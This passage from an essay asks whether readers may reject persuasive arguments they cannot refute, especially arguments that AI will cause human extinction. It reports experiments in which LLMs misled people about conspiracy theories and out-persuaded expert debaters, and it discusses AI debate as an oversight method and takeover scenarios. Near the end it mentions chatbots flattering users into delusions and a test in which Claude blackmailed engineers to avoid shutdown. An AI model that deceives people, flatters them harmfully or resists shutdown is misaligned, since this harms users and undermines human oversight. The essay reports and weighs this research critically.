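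They then told an ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments for the conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, partly because in 15% of the conversations it did not really argue for the theory. Its arguments against them were about as effective as before. This suggests that truth gains an advantage when advocates can't make things up. But many of the misleading conversations contained few false statements. In the most accurate quarter of the first experiment's conversations, arguments for the conspiracy still raised belief by 10.7 points. A listener could have checked most of those facts, found them true and still been misled by the selection, as with the coin flips in Yudkowsky's example.

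True arguments did better than false ones when Costello and colleagues asked people what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after talking to one of four newer LLMs. Arguments against the theory raised the share who would publish a post opposing it by 22 points. Arguments for it raised the share who would publish a supportive post by at most 9 points with any of the LLMs, and even that increase could be chance. People apparently need better reasons to repeat a conclusion publicly than to believe it.

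### The number of claims

A persuader can succeed by making many factual claims, accurate or not. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and checked 466,769 of the LLMs' claims. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Both methods worked by getting the LLMs to use more information. Where they made an LLM more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

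*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, mostly about ten British policy questions. The LLMs moved opinion by 4.6 points more than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. When limited to short messages at human speed, the LLMs did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners hardly noticed the inaccuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

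Policy questions have no agreed right answers, so neither experiment gives a likelihood ratio. They do suggest giving little weight to how many facts an author can produce. It may also help to wait before acting on an argument. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the LLMs' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though they could not test whether sound conclusions last longer than unsound ones.

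### When the right answer wins

Psychologists who study reasoning in groups often find that good arguments do persuade people. A standard problem in this research is the Wason selection task. You see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. You have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4, but the right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Once someone has explained this, you can see for yourself that it is right.

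In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave people arguments against their own answers to problems with a demonstrable solution, and many switched to the correct answer. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a surprising correct answer spread through large groups that could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers. Jones and colleagues' results fit this, since their LLM was no more persuasive with true answers than with false ones when it gave no reasons.

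The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* calls this pattern "truth wins", and adds that discussion helps most when people disagree but share an interest in getting the answer right. In six studies using the Wason task, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that both laypeople and specialists underestimated how much discussion improves reasoning (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*). Alexander's pessimism about argument may partly reflect this mistake, at least for problems like the Wason task.

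Jones and colleagues' questions had right answers too, yet their LLM defended wrong ones almost as successfully. The difference is probably in what the listener could check. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, which you can confirm by doubling once. When the LLM had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. Another question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. Checking that answer requires knowing how high mountains are and how rough billiard balls are, and most listeners would have had to take those figures from the LLM. It repeatedly got the scaled height of Mount Everest wrong, even when it was defending the true answer.

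### Hearing both sides

Researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two advocates defend opposite answers in front of a judge. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which the judge hears a single advocate who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested both with LLMs as the advocates. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with a stronger consultant and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites two other sets of experiments, from 2023 and 2024, in which judges also did worse under consultancy than under debate.

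Debate has also helped people judge real controversies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing from a single consultant. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, the consultant lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

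If these judges were equally good at recognising true and false claims, then by my arithmetic their verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 after a debate and 1.5 after a consultancy. It would have been 1.7 before the debate, so debate added a modest amount to what the judges already knew.

The most recent results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. LLM judges did not benefit consistently. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though its decline could be due to chance. The paper also claims that the human benefit transfers to related subtopics, but the p-value for that difference is 1.0, so the result is no evidence that hearing one debate improves judgment on the next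 question.

Costello and colleagues gave participants whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory a second conversation, which rebutted the chatbot's false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging, but the researchers had also told those participants that the first chatbot had misled them, whereas nobody told Alexander who was misleading him when he read Velikovsky and his critics.

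### Experiments with AI risk arguments

A few experiments have used arguments about AI risk, including one by Alexander himself. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, compared four essays on AI risk with a control. Readers' concern rose by an average of 0.5 points, and the average in every group ended between 5 and 6. All four essays did better than the control, but the differences among the four were not statistically significant. The essays therefore persuaded people a little, but the experiment did not show that better arguments persuade them more.

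AI Impacts' poll found an even smaller effect. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary, about 570 people took part. When they read arguments without counterarguments, their estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3%. When they also read counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The results also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, so a shift as small as 1.3% is not very informative.

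*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of people who attended a March 2026 event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for AI doom. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after, the median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70%. Attendees' estimates and their confidence in them had both risen. However, the attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group.

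None of these experiments can give a likelihood ratio for the AI doom argument, because nobody yet knows whether its conclusion is true. They measure how far the argument moves people, but you would also need to know how far an equally skilful argument for a false conclusion about AI would move them. A better test would have advocates argue for old AI forecasts that have since proved right or wrong, to people who don't know the outcome.

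### Do the helpful conditions hold for forecasts about AI?

You can check whether the conclusion of the AI doom argument follows from its premises, much as you can check the four cards, but some of the premises are forecasts. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the premise that people won't work out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. That is a prediction that researchers will fail at something they are still working on, and you can't confirm it from what you already know. You are then in the same position as someone asked about the billiard ball.

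Hearing both sides is easier, because capable people argue publicly for and against AI doom, so a reader can set up a rough debate for himself. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that his verdict might have a likelihood ratio of about 2, in which case a verdict for doom would raise a 2% prior to about 4%. I think that ratio is optimistic, because the judges already knew something about COVID-19 and the claims they judged had known answers.

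Expertise may help less than you would expect. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who said they knew more about a subject answered more questions correctly, but they were no harder to talk out of their answers. Only 3% rated themselves as advanced, so this is weak evidence about real specialists. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but their resistance helps only if it is stronger against false arguments than true ones.

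Telling listeners the correct answer after each conversation made a large difference, but mainly by teaching them whom to trust. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the LLM first defended either four right answers or four wrong ones, then tried to talk the listener out of a correct answer they were very sure of. With feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time after defending right answers and 21% of the time after defending wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance, so defending four wrong answers did not appear to make the LLM less persuasive.

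People who predict AI doom cannot get useful feedback on the prediction itself, because if they are right, nobody will be able to learn from it. Predictions about earlier steps, such as when an AI system will pass a particular test, can be checked, and forecasting tournaments score some of them. The results can show who understands the pace of AI progress, but someone can be right about the pace and wrong about whether it ends in disaster.

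## Why do some people apply the stance to arguments for AI doom?

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, applied Alexander's policy to AI in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. In his twenties, he used to listen to a radio host interview conspiracy theorists as he drove home at night in Vermont. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was "an incredibly persuadable person". He later had the same feeling when he read about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, and was delighted to find Alexander's essay.

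Cegłowski said that many people who believe in the danger are "freakishly smart" and can out-argue you. He wondered whether they were right, or whether very clever people are prone to this belief and unusually good at spreading it. He imagined visitors in robes who come to your door and, within an hour, completely persuade you that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you consider only their argument, you should join them. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and he thinks you should give weight to that even when you can't answer them. He had objections both to the argument for AI doom and to the people and culture around it.

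### Convinced by each side in turn

The journalist Sigal Samuel describes a similar experience in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025). She found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compelling as she read it. Then she read people who think AI is a normal technology, which society will adapt to as it did to electricity, and found them compelling too. She compares this to the drawing that looks like a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to say which of two arguments is stronger, but here she could hardly keep both in mind at once.

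She took this as a sign that she was comparing two worldviews, each made of assumptions, ways of reading evidence, predictions and values that support one another. A faulty part is hard to spot while you are looking at the whole. She proposes taking each story apart, so she is less pessimistic than Alexander, who gave up judging such stories himself.

Samuel's experience is some evidence that a convincing case about AI has a low likelihood ratio for her. It is weaker evidence than Alexander got from his crackpots, because both sides of the AI debate could be right about much of what they say. Someone can accept both that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that society usually adapts to new technology. Only the two sides' conclusions are incompatible, and Samuel doesn't report being fully convinced of either.

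A blogger who used to believe in AI doom came closer to Alexander's back and forth. In a post on Deep Dish, he explained that he had changed his mind partly because he thought LLMs would not turn into agents with goals of their own. He also followed the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that any mind that can explain things at all can in principle explain everything that can be explained. On this view, an AI with that ability would be a person like us, and we could reason with it.

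Hundreds of people responded, and he answered the main objections in *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. One commenter pointed out that serial killers are also people, but they think at human speed and we can imprison them. The blogger had no good answer. He then discussed it on a podcast with sceptics of doom, one of whom argued that even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments in the physical world. This didn't reassure him, because an AI that had read every book could do a lot of useful thinking before it needed an experiment. He ended up "slightly closer to the doomer camp" than when he wrote the first post, though more confident in some of his other claims.

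Unlike Alexander with Velikovsky, though, the blogger can say which objection changed his mind and which claims he still accepts. That looks more like ordinary learning than learned helplessness.

The blogger continued to doubt that LLMs would get anywhere near general agency, but that doubt now looks less justified. He noted that agents which could do hour-long tasks half the time still struggled to order a burrito. In May 2026 METR, which produced the hour-long figure, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours on the same measure. His other complaint, that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, may still be valid.

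Sarah Constantin, whom he quotes in his original post, has also changed her position. In 2023 she wrote an essay explaining why she was not an AI doomer, mainly because she doubted that machine-learning models would acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. She withdraws that argument in *Rethinking AI*. She now expects the industry to create real minds sooner or later, though she is still not worried on an emotional level. Both writers had objected to particular steps of the argument, so they could notice when an objection failed, whereas a reader who had simply declined to be moved would have had no specific objection to revise.

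### Loose words and long chains

Cegłowski's first objection to the content is that people use "intelligence" to mean too many things. It can mean reasoning like a human, being good at designing AI, understanding how people behave, or predicting the future. Suppose someone argues that a system more intelligent than its designers could improve its own design, and that a system more intelligent than us could manipulate us. The first claim is about skill at engineering and the second about skill with people, and a system could have one without the other. Both claims sound reasonable, so a listener who doesn't notice the change in meaning will find no faulty step.

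The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, answered the talk point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The response concedes that a lot of bad futurism makes this mistake, but denies that Bostrom does. It then restates the case with hardly any use of the word "intelligence". Human brains evolved to solve our ancestors' problems, yet they also design submarines, particle accelerators and drugs. Some problem-solving abilities must therefore be very general, and they would help with strategy and new technology, which help to win conflicts. This is a good reply, and a reader can test any essay for the same flaw by replacing "intelligence" with a particular skill at each step and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

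Cegłowski also argued that intelligence is less powerful than believers assume. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and said an AI on a server would also have to get what it wants by talking. MIRI replied that people are much easier to persuade than cats, and that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues favour MIRI on persuasion, since LLMs using only text changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. But changing someone's view on a policy question is far easier than persuading them to hand over control of a factory.

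His complaint about long arguments is harder to answer. He distrusts people who reach "preposterous conclusions from a long chain of abstract reasoning" and feel sure of them. He counts six premises in Bostrom's case. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true is 53%, and at 80% each it is 26%. These figures overstate the problem for Bostrom, because extra premises weaken an argument only if they are doubtful, and Cegłowski readily accepts some of the six, such as the premise that thinking minds exist.

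The arithmetic is a stronger objection to near-certainty. Soares told Samuel that he puts the odds of death from superintelligence above 95%, and Yudkowsky has said 99.5%. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises in their book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The review adds two implicit premises, which it considers equally important and which the book barely argues for. If the conclusion needs all five, a 95% probability requires each premise to be about 99% likely, given the ones before it, and 99.5% requires about 99.9% each. These are very high probabilities for forecasts about systems nobody has built. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also considers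 several points in the book's case unsettled.

But someone who gives each of the five premises only an 80% chance of being true still gets a 33% chance of extinction, which is terrible. The true figure could be higher, since disaster might happen in a way that doesn't require all five. So although a long chain of premises is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's confidence, it hardly justifies ignoring the danger.

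Some people also reach the worry without following a chain of argument. Borretti, in *The Education of a Doomer*, describes a slow accumulation of small observations, each pointing slightly towards human disempowerment. One was the spread of AI-written text into blog posts, software projects, newspapers and even a paper arguing against the use of LLMs in mathematics. Refuting one observation wouldn't defeat a case like this. But he would probably have seen most of that text whether or not AI will ever disempower anyone, so each observation may have a likelihood ratio barely above 1. The observations also can't count as separate pieces of evidence, because they share a cause: LLMs are cheap and convenient.

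### Distrusting the people as well as the argument

Even if you find the argument persuasive, Cegłowski thinks the culture around it should make you hesitate. He compares it to a religion, with an all-powerful being, an urgent need to act and a need for money. Believers also think trillions of future lives are at stake, so they consider it irrational to work on anything else. He says enthusiasts give you more credit the more outlandish your ideas are, because they think following an argument "all the way to the last station" shows courage.

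If he is right, a newcomer to the community would see a biased sample of arguments, because people who reached moderate conclusions would get less attention. The strangest conclusions would then look better supported than they are. MIRI disagrees that crazier ideas do better. Its impression was that wilder ideas make headlines but don't attract more talent or funding, and that researchers engaged more with Bostrom than with the futurist Ray Kurzweil because Bostrom reasoned more carefully. Both sides offer only examples and impressions, and MIRI is judging its own field.

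The Deep Dish blogger faced milder social pressure. One commenter urged him to form a "pragmatic alliance of convenience" with the people he disagreed with, because even the lesser dangers he accepted were serious enough. He replied that he wouldn't lie about his beliefs to help the cause. If many people accepted such invitations, more people would publicly endorse the argument for AI doom than were convinced by it, and anyone who judged the argument by its number of supporters would overestimate its strength.

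MIRI's main reply is that appearances matter little once you have heard the arguments, since two people can both look like cranks when only one has good arguments. That is correct for a listener who can tell good arguments from bad ones, but Cegłowski's point is that he can't always do so. A person who would believe the UFO visitors after an hour has to rely partly on their robes, because he judges appearances better than arguments.

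MIRI's stronger reply to Cegłowski is that a useful argument is more likely to work if its conclusion is true than if it is false, and that objections should have to pass the same test. Many of Cegłowski's objections would count equally against unusual claims that turned out to be right. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone could have dismissed him because almost nobody in history has done so. Similarly, anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly thought they could fly would have lost.

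You can work out how much the culture should count as evidence. Nobody has measured how often alarms about the end of the world attract zealous followers who ask for money, but suppose 80% of false alarms do. True alarms would often attract them too, since a real danger is also frightening, so suppose 60% of those do. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, and seeing such followers lowers a 2% probability of doom to about 1.5%. If only 20% of true alarms attracted them, the probability would fall to 0.5%. Cegłowski has given a reason to lower your estimate, but the difference between true and false alarms would have to be very large to justify ignoring AI doom on this ground alone.

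The people who take the risk seriously are also a more mixed group than the visitors in robes. In 2017, MIRI's list of them already included prominent AI researchers such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto and Shane Legg at Google DeepMind.

### Arguments that could justify anything

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, blames styles of reasoning rather than gullible readers. In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Buterin (2025) asks how hard it is to abuse a way of arguing to support whatever you had already decided for other reasons. "If your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing," he writes. This is Alexander's point about a likelihood ratio of 1, applied to a type of argument. That makes it easier to use, because you can check whether the same type of argument also supports the opposite conclusion.

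Cegłowski complains that AI alarmists multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, and this style of argument does badly on Buterin's test. If trillions of future lives depend on avoiding a disaster, a one in a million chance of preventing it seems to outweigh everything else. But Yudkowsky also told Samuel that superintelligence is our species' only bet for eventually colonising the galaxies. Someone could multiply those same trillions of lives by a tiny chance that delay will make us miss the opportunity, and conclude that we should build superintelligence as soon as possible.

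Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue this way in their book. They think that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will almost certainly die, so the lives of people now alive are enough to make their case. Buterin's test is a good reason to reject some arguments for working on AI risk, particularly those that start from a tiny probability, but it doesn't refute an argument that the probability is high.

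Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They want to engage with their critics, but they find no standard argument or single text that unites people who worry about AI. A critic who refutes one version may be told that the real argument is a different one. A commenter replying to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Barnett and his coauthors insisted on empirical evidence and disregarded every other kind. Another answer is that Yudkowsky and Soares had by then set out their version in a book, whose premises anyone can list and attack, and that refuting it would be worthwhile even though it is only one version.

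To defend against clever reasoning, Buterin recommends having fixed principles that override it and avoiding incentives that would distort your thinking. He advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up progress towards fully autonomous AI. Samuel reports that some of Yudkowsky's followers were so persuaded by his ideas that they joined the major AI companies, hoping to make them safer. Buterin's rule would have stopped at least some of them. They could have used a plausible argument to justify a well-paid job at a company they considered dangerous, and they would have found it hard to tell whether the argument or the job had persuaded them.

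His rule restricts only what you do. You can think AI doom quite likely and still follow the rule, whereas Alexander's policy is to leave your belief where it was. But the rule also forbids the good exceptions. A safety researcher who follows it will stay away from a company even if she really could have made it much safer from inside.

### Who gains from each conclusion

Critics often say that AI companies encourage fear of AI because it advertises their products. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who thinks OpenAI benefits when everyone believes its technology could remake or destroy the world. That is a plausible motive for a company, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares well, because they want to stop all efforts to build superintelligence, by bombing data centres if necessary. They do have other incentives, since they have a book to sell and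 an institute to fund.

The people offering reassurance have incentives too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published their essay on the website of their own AI company, Mechanize, and open it by acknowledging that critics say their work will destroy the world. It would be very convenient for them if the critics were wrong. Readers can also have a motive to accept reassurance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* is a standard statement of the calmer view. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens says she thinks it is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. She is guessing about other people's minds, but she also has detailed objections to the essay.

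Reassuring arguments are also selected for how well they spread. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold Cegłowski's talk almost ten years after he gave it. The talk is funny and easy to remember, so people would have passed it on whether or not he was right. If you discount a frightening essay because a thousand people shared it, you should also discount a comforting one that spread the same way, though not necessarily by as much.

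One answer to the charge of motivated reasoning is that some proponents started on the other side. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence, and Samuel reports that he changed his mind after studying AI more closely. His original hopes gave him a reason to resist the conclusion that it was dangerous, so his reversal is better evidence than the opinion of someone who was always afraid of AI. The evidence is still limited, because he already believed that superintelligence was possible and would transform the world, which many sceptics doubt, and he has since spent two decades working on the danger. The Deep Dish blogger first changed his mind in the opposite direction. We can't learn much from conversions without knowing how many people move each way after studying the subject, and nobody seems to have counted them.

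### What people can now test

In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it was interesting to think about but nobody could do experiments on it. MIRI agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions was "a huge problem", but added that you have to rely more on argument when a failed test would do more harm. You can test an idea about sandcastles by building one, but testing a bad aeroplane may kill the pilot, and a test of human extinction would kill everyone.

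Researchers can now test some premises of the arguments for AI doom on existing systems, including the premise that developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend. Samuel describes chatbots that agreed with users so enthusiastically that some came to believe they were messiahs or had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Nobody trained the chatbots to do this, and they kept flattering people in dangerous ways after the companies tried to stop it. A reader can accept this evidence without trusting a long argument. It supports the premise, but flattery is very different from seizing power, and companies have a commercial reason to fix it because it makes their products worse.

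Other results are harder to interpret. In one test, Anthropic's Claude blackmailed engineers who were going to shut it down. The Deep Dish blogger was unimpressed because the researchers had prompted it to play a part, and Claude otherwise lets people close it billions of times a day without protest. Commenters on his first post had argued that a system doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being shut down, only a goal that it can't achieve once it is off. The blogger accepts this reasoning for agents but doubts that an LLM is one. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give a system an ordinary task and see whether it resists being shut down when nothing in the prompt suggests that it should.

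Even that experiment would cover only systems that people can still shut down. Cegłowski began his talk with the physicists at Los Alamos, who asked before the first atomic test whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They did the calculation instead of dismissing the question as outlandish, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody knows of comparable laws for AI, so neither he nor Yudkowsky can do the equivalent calculation.

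## May you reject an argument when you cannot find its flaw?

Like sceptics about AI doom, people in the past have faced arguments they could neither answer nor believe. In the fifth century BC, Zeno of Elea argued that nothing moves. To reach the door, you must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. There is always another half to cover, so you never arrive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes*, Zeno was defending Parmenides, who held that all change is an illusion. Critics had ridiculed Parmenides, and Zeno tried to show that their own view led to equally absurd conclusions.

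Mathematicians now answer that infinitely many distances can have a finite total. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... equals exactly 1. But they had no rigorous theory of such sums until the nineteenth century, and hardly anyone thinks people before then should have doubted they could reach the door.

### Moore's reversal

The philosopher G. E. Moore turned this reaction into a method. You can't consistently accept all the premises of a valid argument and reject its conclusion, but you can choose which to give up. If you are surer that the conclusion is false than that the premises are all true, you should conclude that at least one premise is false, even if you don't know which. Moore used this against sceptics who argued that he couldn't know he had a hand. Jeremy Fantl (2018), in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, notes that Moore didn't much care where Bertrand Russell's argument for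 scepticism went wrong, though Moore was "inclined to think" that one particular premise was false. Doulas and Welchance, in *Against philosophical proofs against common sense*, describe the same attitude to Zeno's arguments against motion: it is much more certain that things move than that his premises are true.

Reversing an argument commits you to doubting its premises, though. A valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise, so your doubts about the premises must add up to at least your doubt about the conclusion. Suppose that the five premises that The Argument's review found in Yudkowsky and Soares's book together imply that a superintelligence would kill everyone. A reader who gives that conclusion a 2% chance has 98% doubt about it, so his doubts about the premises must average at least about 20% each. If he gives each premise a 90% chance, his doubts add up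 to only 50%, and he can't consistently give the conclusion less than a 50% chance. He doesn't have to know which premise is false, but he can't be nearly certain of all five. When Alexander agrees that an argument makes complete sense and still rejects its conclusion, he can only mean that the premises look true to him, not that he believes them.

You also can't reject an argument just because its conclusion sounds incredible. Many people find it hard to believe that in a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, but the chance is just over 50%, and the calculation uses assumptions nearly everyone would accept. Someone who rejected one of those assumptions because the answer sounded wrong would be misusing Moore's method, because their intuition about birthdays is less reliable than the calculation.

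Moore's method seems to conflict with the Socratic advice to follow the argument where it leads. Thomas Kelly's *Following the Argument Where It Leads* (2011) interprets that ideal as a "modalized reasonableness". Roughly, you follow the argument if you respond reasonably to your evidence and would still have done so if it had supported a different conclusion. On this reading, you needn't accept a conclusion just because you can't find a flaw in the argument for it. Seeing people walk about is also evidence, and you can consider it when you assess Zeno's argument against motion. Fantl cites Kelly's paper as a defence of a kind of closed-mindedness towards arguments like Zeno's.

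Other philosophers protect common sense in a similar way. Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, quotes David Lewis, who thought it was not philosophy's business to undermine our existing opinions to any great extent. McPherson, in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, admits that Moore's kind of argument may strike some readers as absurd, but thinks it deserves careful examination, if only because many prominent philosophers endorse it.

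Frances, in *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense*, replies that common sense cannot always win, because it contradicts itself. Anyone with less than one cent is not rich. If anyone with less than one cent is not rich, then anyone with less than two cents is not rich, and so on, a cent at a time, up to a trillion dollars. It is also common sense that some people with less than a trillion dollars are rich. Each of these claims sounds obvious, but they can't all be true. Doulas and Welchance reject this proof. Even if it works, it shows only that some commonsense claim is false, and you can still be surer that things move than that Zeno's premises are true. But the proof is a reason not to trust a claim merely because it sounds obvious.

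### The dogmatism paradox

If you can know that an argument's conclusion is false, it might seem that you never need to listen to the argument. Gilbert Harman published a paradox about this in 1973 and credited it to Saul Kripke. Suppose you know that Tom stole a library book.

1. You know that Tom stole the book.
2. If Tom stole the book, any evidence that he didn't is misleading, because it supports something false.
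3. So you know that any evidence of his innocence you meet in future will be misleading.
4. You may ignore evidence that you know is misleading.
5. So you may ignore any future evidence of Tom's innocence.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would allow anyone who knows something to stop listening to people who disagree about it. Most people reject the argument before they can say what is wrong with it. This is Moore's reversal again, used against dogmatism.

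Harman's answer, which Fantl calls the standard one, is that you can lose this knowledge, because "having the new evidence can make it true that I no longer know". Suppose the librarian shows you a video of someone else taking the book. The video is fake and Tom really is the thief, but you can't tell. You no longer know that Tom did it, so you no longer know that the video is misleading, and you may no longer ignore it.

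You can sometimes know that an argument's conclusion is false even if you can't answer the argument. Most people can't answer Zeno's arguments against motion, yet they still know that things move. John Stuart Mill came close to denying that such knowledge is possible, since he thought you should suspend judgement if you can't refute the reasons on the other side. Scott Aikin (2011) thinks you are justified in a belief only if you can answer the standing case against it.

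### Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness

Fantl argues that the same can be true of controversial matters. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if, after spending a reasonable time on it, you find every step compelling and have at most a vague hunch about what is wrong. You are closed-minded towards an argument if finding it apparently flawless would not lower your confidence, and you cannot be open-minded towards it unless it would. By this definition, Alexander is closed-minded about ancient history, but Fantl would not necessarily criticise him for it.

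You can still know something despite an argument against it whose flaw you cannot find, if you have evidence that other people lack. A murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon may have no idea how they got there, but he still knows he committed the murder because he remembers it. Fantl sets such cases aside and considers only arguments that would convince many people even if they had all your evidence.

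Fantl starts with his Principle of Modesty, which says that an apparently flawless argument could easily exist against any controversial fact that a layperson knows. Clever people want to construct such arguments, and they may use methods that the layperson can't assess. But if you can know something even though such an argument could easily exist, discovering that it does exist will often make little difference. Fantl compares this to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* where Sam sees evil things happening at home in a magic mirror and decides to go back. Galadriel points out that he already knew such things might well be happening and still hadn't wanted to go home without his master.

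This also explains why Harman's answer doesn't settle the matter. You had no reason to expect a video that clears Tom, but if you know that vaccines don't cause autism, you should already expect that someone has written an essay to the contrary that you can't refute. Kelly made a related point in 2005, arguing that you should remain unmoved by an argument if your own limitations are a better explanation than its soundness for your failure to find a flaw. Both philosophers think this stubbornness can be modest, because it rests on a low opinion of your own ability to spot mistakes.

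Fantl concludes that ignorance can protect knowledge. Suppose an argument uses advanced statistics. A layperson should expect to find no flaw in it whether or not it is sound, so his failure to find one is weak evidence that it is sound. A statistician would expect to catch a mistake if there were one, so her failure is much stronger evidence, and she may have to give up a belief that the layperson can keep. An author can remove this protection by teaching readers how to assess the argument's methods. Readers who still can't find a flaw then have less justification for dismissing the argument.

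He also doubts people's judgement when they do find a flaw. People look harder for mistakes in arguments against their own beliefs, and sometimes see mistakes that aren't there. So a sceptic who finds a flaw in an essay on AI doom may have only slightly better evidence against its argument than one who finds none.

If you disregard your opponent's case because you can't judge arguments, it seems you should disregard your own too, which leaves neither of you with an advantage. Fantl answers that people judge some things better than others, so you can keep your knowledge if it rests on reasons you are competent to assess and the argument against it depends on methods you aren't competent to assess. He also requires that you knew it to begin with, and by a comfortable margin.

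Nathan Ballantyne (2015) is less optimistic about how often anyone meets that standard. He imagines someone who thought carefully about an economic question fifteen years ago, then had a family and a busy job. A search now returns thousands of results, including many articles and books this person has never read. Ballantyne thinks it is usually no longer rational for the person to keep the old opinion without knowing what that evidence contains. He makes an exception if the person has reason to distrust the source, as with a study of smoking funded by a cigarette company, or has conclusive evidence for the opinion, which Ballantyne thinks is rare in economics and philosophy. Fantl doesn't think the two positions conflict, but he believes people keep their knowledge more often, even when they have only a casual acquaintance with the evidence.

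Another problem is that people can't always tell knowledge from strong conviction. Someone surrounded by people who agree with him may be sure he knows the truth and treat every good objection as the clever but misleading argument he was expecting. He would believe that Fantl's defence covers him, but it doesn't, because he doesn't know what he thinks he knows.

### Defer, suspend judgement or think for yourself

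Michael Huemer's argument depends less on what you already believe. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Huemer (2005) considers an ordinary person who wants to form a true belief about a public controversy or, failing that, to avoid a false one. He describes three strategies she could use: adopt the view that most experts hold (Credulity), suspend judgement (Skepticism), or weigh the evidence and arguments herself without relying on anyone's authority (Critical Thinking).

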